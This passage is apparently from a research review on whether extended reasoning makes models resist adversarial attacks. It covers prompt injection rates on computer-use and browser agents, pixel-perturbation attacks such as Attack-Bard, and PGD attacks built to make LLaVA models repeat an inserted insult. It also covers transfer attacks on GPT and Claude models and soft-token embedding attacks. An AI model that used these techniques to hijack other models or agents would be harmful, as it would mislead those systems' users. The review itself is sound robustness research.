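Results for newer commercial models are mixed. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results, gives success rates for single attacks on models operating a computer. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 12.0% with extended reasoning and 14.4% without it, and the rate for Claude Mythos Preview was 0.43% with it and 0.39% without. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports rates of 0.5% with reasoning and zero without it in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. Each comparison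 covers only two reasoning settings, and the rates are often too low to show a trend. Company reports may also not test the effect of reasoning, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, where all the safety evaluations use the lowest reasoning setting.

### Altered pictures and o1

To test image attacks, Zaremba and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that Dong and colleagues altered in 2023 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Each pixel value could change by up to 16/255. Dong and colleagues built the attacks on other image models and relied on them transferring to Bard. The same photographs also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues asked the version of o1 that accepts images to choose a label for each photograph. Its error rate fell from 46% with little reasoning to 39% with the most reasoning they tried, a difference of about 14 photographs.

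Zaremba and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they counted every wrong label, including mistakes the model would have made on the original photograph. Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on the originals. If that accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, for example, the attack success rate among pictures the model labelled correctly before the attack would have gone only from 32.5% to 32.2%. Much of the seven-point gain could therefore come from better recognition of unaltered photographs.

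The image and text experiments are not closely matched. The image experiments used a different version of o1 and added prompts that emphasised robustness. An image attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label, whereas the arithmetic attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. However, nobody had optimised the images against o1, so they were a fairly weak attack, yet longer reasoning still left most of the errors in place.

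### Making the image encoder robust first

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can follow an instruction to resist an attack only if it can still make sense of the input. Adversarial training makes attacked pictures familiar, so it should make later reasoning more useful. The team includes Bartoldson and Kailkhura, who worked on the CIFAR-10 scaling laws, and Fort.

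Their main comparison uses three versions of LLaVA. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA has an image encoder fine-tuned against attacks of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA was trained against attacks of up to 8/255, both when its encoder first learned from captioned pictures and when the whole model learned to answer questions. The table gives the models' scores under attack. The first two score columns measure caption quality, and the last two give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

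| Model | Test budget | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4/255 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 4/255 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 23.0% | 9.1% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 8/255 | 95.4 | 57.0 | 61.0% | 32.4% |

The published table appears to list a larger budget for Delta2-LLaVA than for the other two. If so, Delta2-LLaVA's lead would be at least as large at equal budgets.

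The team then tested whether telling the model to resist would help. They wrote an insulting sentence on a photograph of baseball players and ran PGD, with a budget of 16/255, to make the model repeat it. One prompt only asked for a description, while the other also told the model to ignore any text in the picture. The researchers began the model's answer with a correct description, so the model could comply by stopping there. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult.

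| Model | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Only the most robust model benefited, as the hypothesis predicts, and the benefit depended largely on the ready-made description. The instruction had little effect on Delta2-LLaVA when the researchers left the description out, and it raised the loss only from 11.3 to 12.3 when they replaced it with random tokens.

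These models were not trained to reason at length, so in another experiment the team lengthened the prompt. They asked for the shape, colour or texture of an object, told the model to trust the prompt if it conflicted with the picture, and stated the correct answer up to five times. At a very large budget of 64/255, five statements raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool Delta2-LLaVA from 25.4 to 63.2, FARE-LLaVA from 6.7 to 9.2, and LLaVA from 6.2 to 7.4. At 16/255, FARE-LLaVA gained more, from 18.8 steps to 27.2, which fits the idea that extra computation helps more when attacks are closer to the training data.

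Much of Delta2-LLaVA's gain came from stating the answer once, which raised the number of steps to 50.8. The further rise of 12.4 steps is less certain, because the two averages have standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4 steps. A model that receives the correct answer in its prompt doesn't have to work it out, so this mainly tests whether the model can still follow instructions.

The team returned to Attack-Bard and asked models to describe each picture before choosing a label, a setup closer to the o1 experiment. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so accuracies are comparable only within each group.

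| Model | Original pictures, direct answer | Original pictures, with reasoning | Attacked pictures, direct answer | Attacked pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 90 billion | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

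The two adversarially trained models gained about as much from reasoning on attacked pictures as on the originals. For the other three, the gain on attacked pictures was about half the gain on the originals or less. These three included the two largest models, so size did not remove the problem. The difference between models on attacked pictures alone is less convincing, because LLaVA gained 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200.

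Delta2-LLaVA scored 62.0% on both sets before any reasoning, so the attack had no overall effect on it. Its 11-point gain therefore shows that reasoning works normally when the encoder already resists the attack, not that reasoning overcame the attack.

The most direct evidence comes from InternVL 3.5, a model with a 20-billion-parameter language part that was trained to reason at length. Researchers fine-tuned its image encoder to resist attacks and ran the model with different reasoning budgets, up to thousands of tokens per picture. Longer reasoning considerably improved accuracy on attacked pictures with the robust encoder but barely improved it with the original one. On an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original version mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong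 label.

However, more initial robustness did not always mean a larger gain from reasoning. Encoders fine-tuned at a budget of 4/255 started with higher accuracy on attacked pictures than those fine-tuned at larger budgets, but they improved less with reasoning and were less accurate on the original pictures. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the improvement that reasoning could have brought.

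### Later tests on pictures

Newer reasoning models are still vulnerable to image attacks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 100 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to make models describe a different scene. They built the attack using only open image encoders and relied on it transferring to the target models. It succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. On o3, which OpenAI trained to reason about pictures, it succeeded 98% of the time. In some cases o3 pointed out suspicious marks in the picture but still described the attacker's scene.

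The same attack succeeded only 60% of the time on the newer GPT-6 Astra, but 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI may have changed the image encoder, the training or how it processes pictures before the model receives them, but the test doesn't show which. Longer reasoning is unlikely to be the cause, given the results for GPT-5.

Some models can crop or mark a picture while reasoning. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models that first cropped the most relevant region lost 26.3% of their accuracy on average when the pictures were corrupted or attacked, compared with 18.6% for models that answered directly. The cropping models started with higher accuracy, though, and were still more accurate in 79 of 96 comparisons. Under PGD, cropping never lowered accuracy. A crop can't remove the attack because it contains the same altered pixels. In *Assessing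 Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), zooming in and highlighting similarly failed to recover the evidence that a faint perturbation had obscured.

Other forms of extra computation can also help. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) rephrase a question about a picture, break it into simpler ones and combine the answers. They report consistent gains under several image attacks without retraining the model. This may be because different questions draw on different parts of the picture, and an attack may not have affected every part.

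### Continuous input or unfamiliar input

At least two differences between images and text could explain why reasoning helps less against image attacks. An attacker can change pixels in very small steps, and the resulting vectors may be unlike any the language model processed in training. Zaremba and colleagues' soft-token attack helps distinguish between these explanations because it gives a text attacker continuous control.

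The researchers optimised embedding vectors on one set of maths problems and tested them on others. The vectors often grew to more than 1,000 times the length of a normal embedding, so the researchers also tried a version that kept them at normal length. Longer reasoning helped the defender in nearly all tasks, but with enough vectors, the attack still worked well at every level of reasoning they tried.

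Reasoning can therefore still be useful when the input is continuous. But longer reasoning may also have weakened the attacker's search for vectors. The attacker optimised the vectors to make the model produce a prerecorded chain of thought, followed by the false answer. During the test the model wrote its own chain, and a longer chain had more chances to depart from the recorded one.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the gap either. A vector 1,000 times the normal length is unfamiliar, and even the normal-length ones could be far from any real token. What the attack leaves unchanged seems to matter more. In the arithmetic task, the sum is in ordinary tokens outside the markers, so a model that ignores the attack can still read the whole problem. In Attack-Bard, the attacker has altered the only evidence of what the picture shows. This is compatible with McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis,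 which concerns the parts of an input, because the sum is a familiar part that the attack cannot change.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They had each LLaVA model describe the attacked pictures and gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the labels. The descriptions were in ordinary English, so Claude's input was neither continuous nor unfamiliar. Yet more reasoning by Claude did not improve accuracy when the descriptions came from the original LLaVA. For example, LLaVA described an American coot, a black water bird, as a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" with or without extended reasoning. Delta2-LLaVA described the same picture as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

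Researchers could test this directly by swapping the two arrangements. In one experiment, an attacker would slightly alter the embeddings of the sum. In another, researchers would place an attacked picture beside an untouched photograph of the same object. If intact evidence is what matters, longer reasoning should help little with the altered sum and much more with the pair of pictures.
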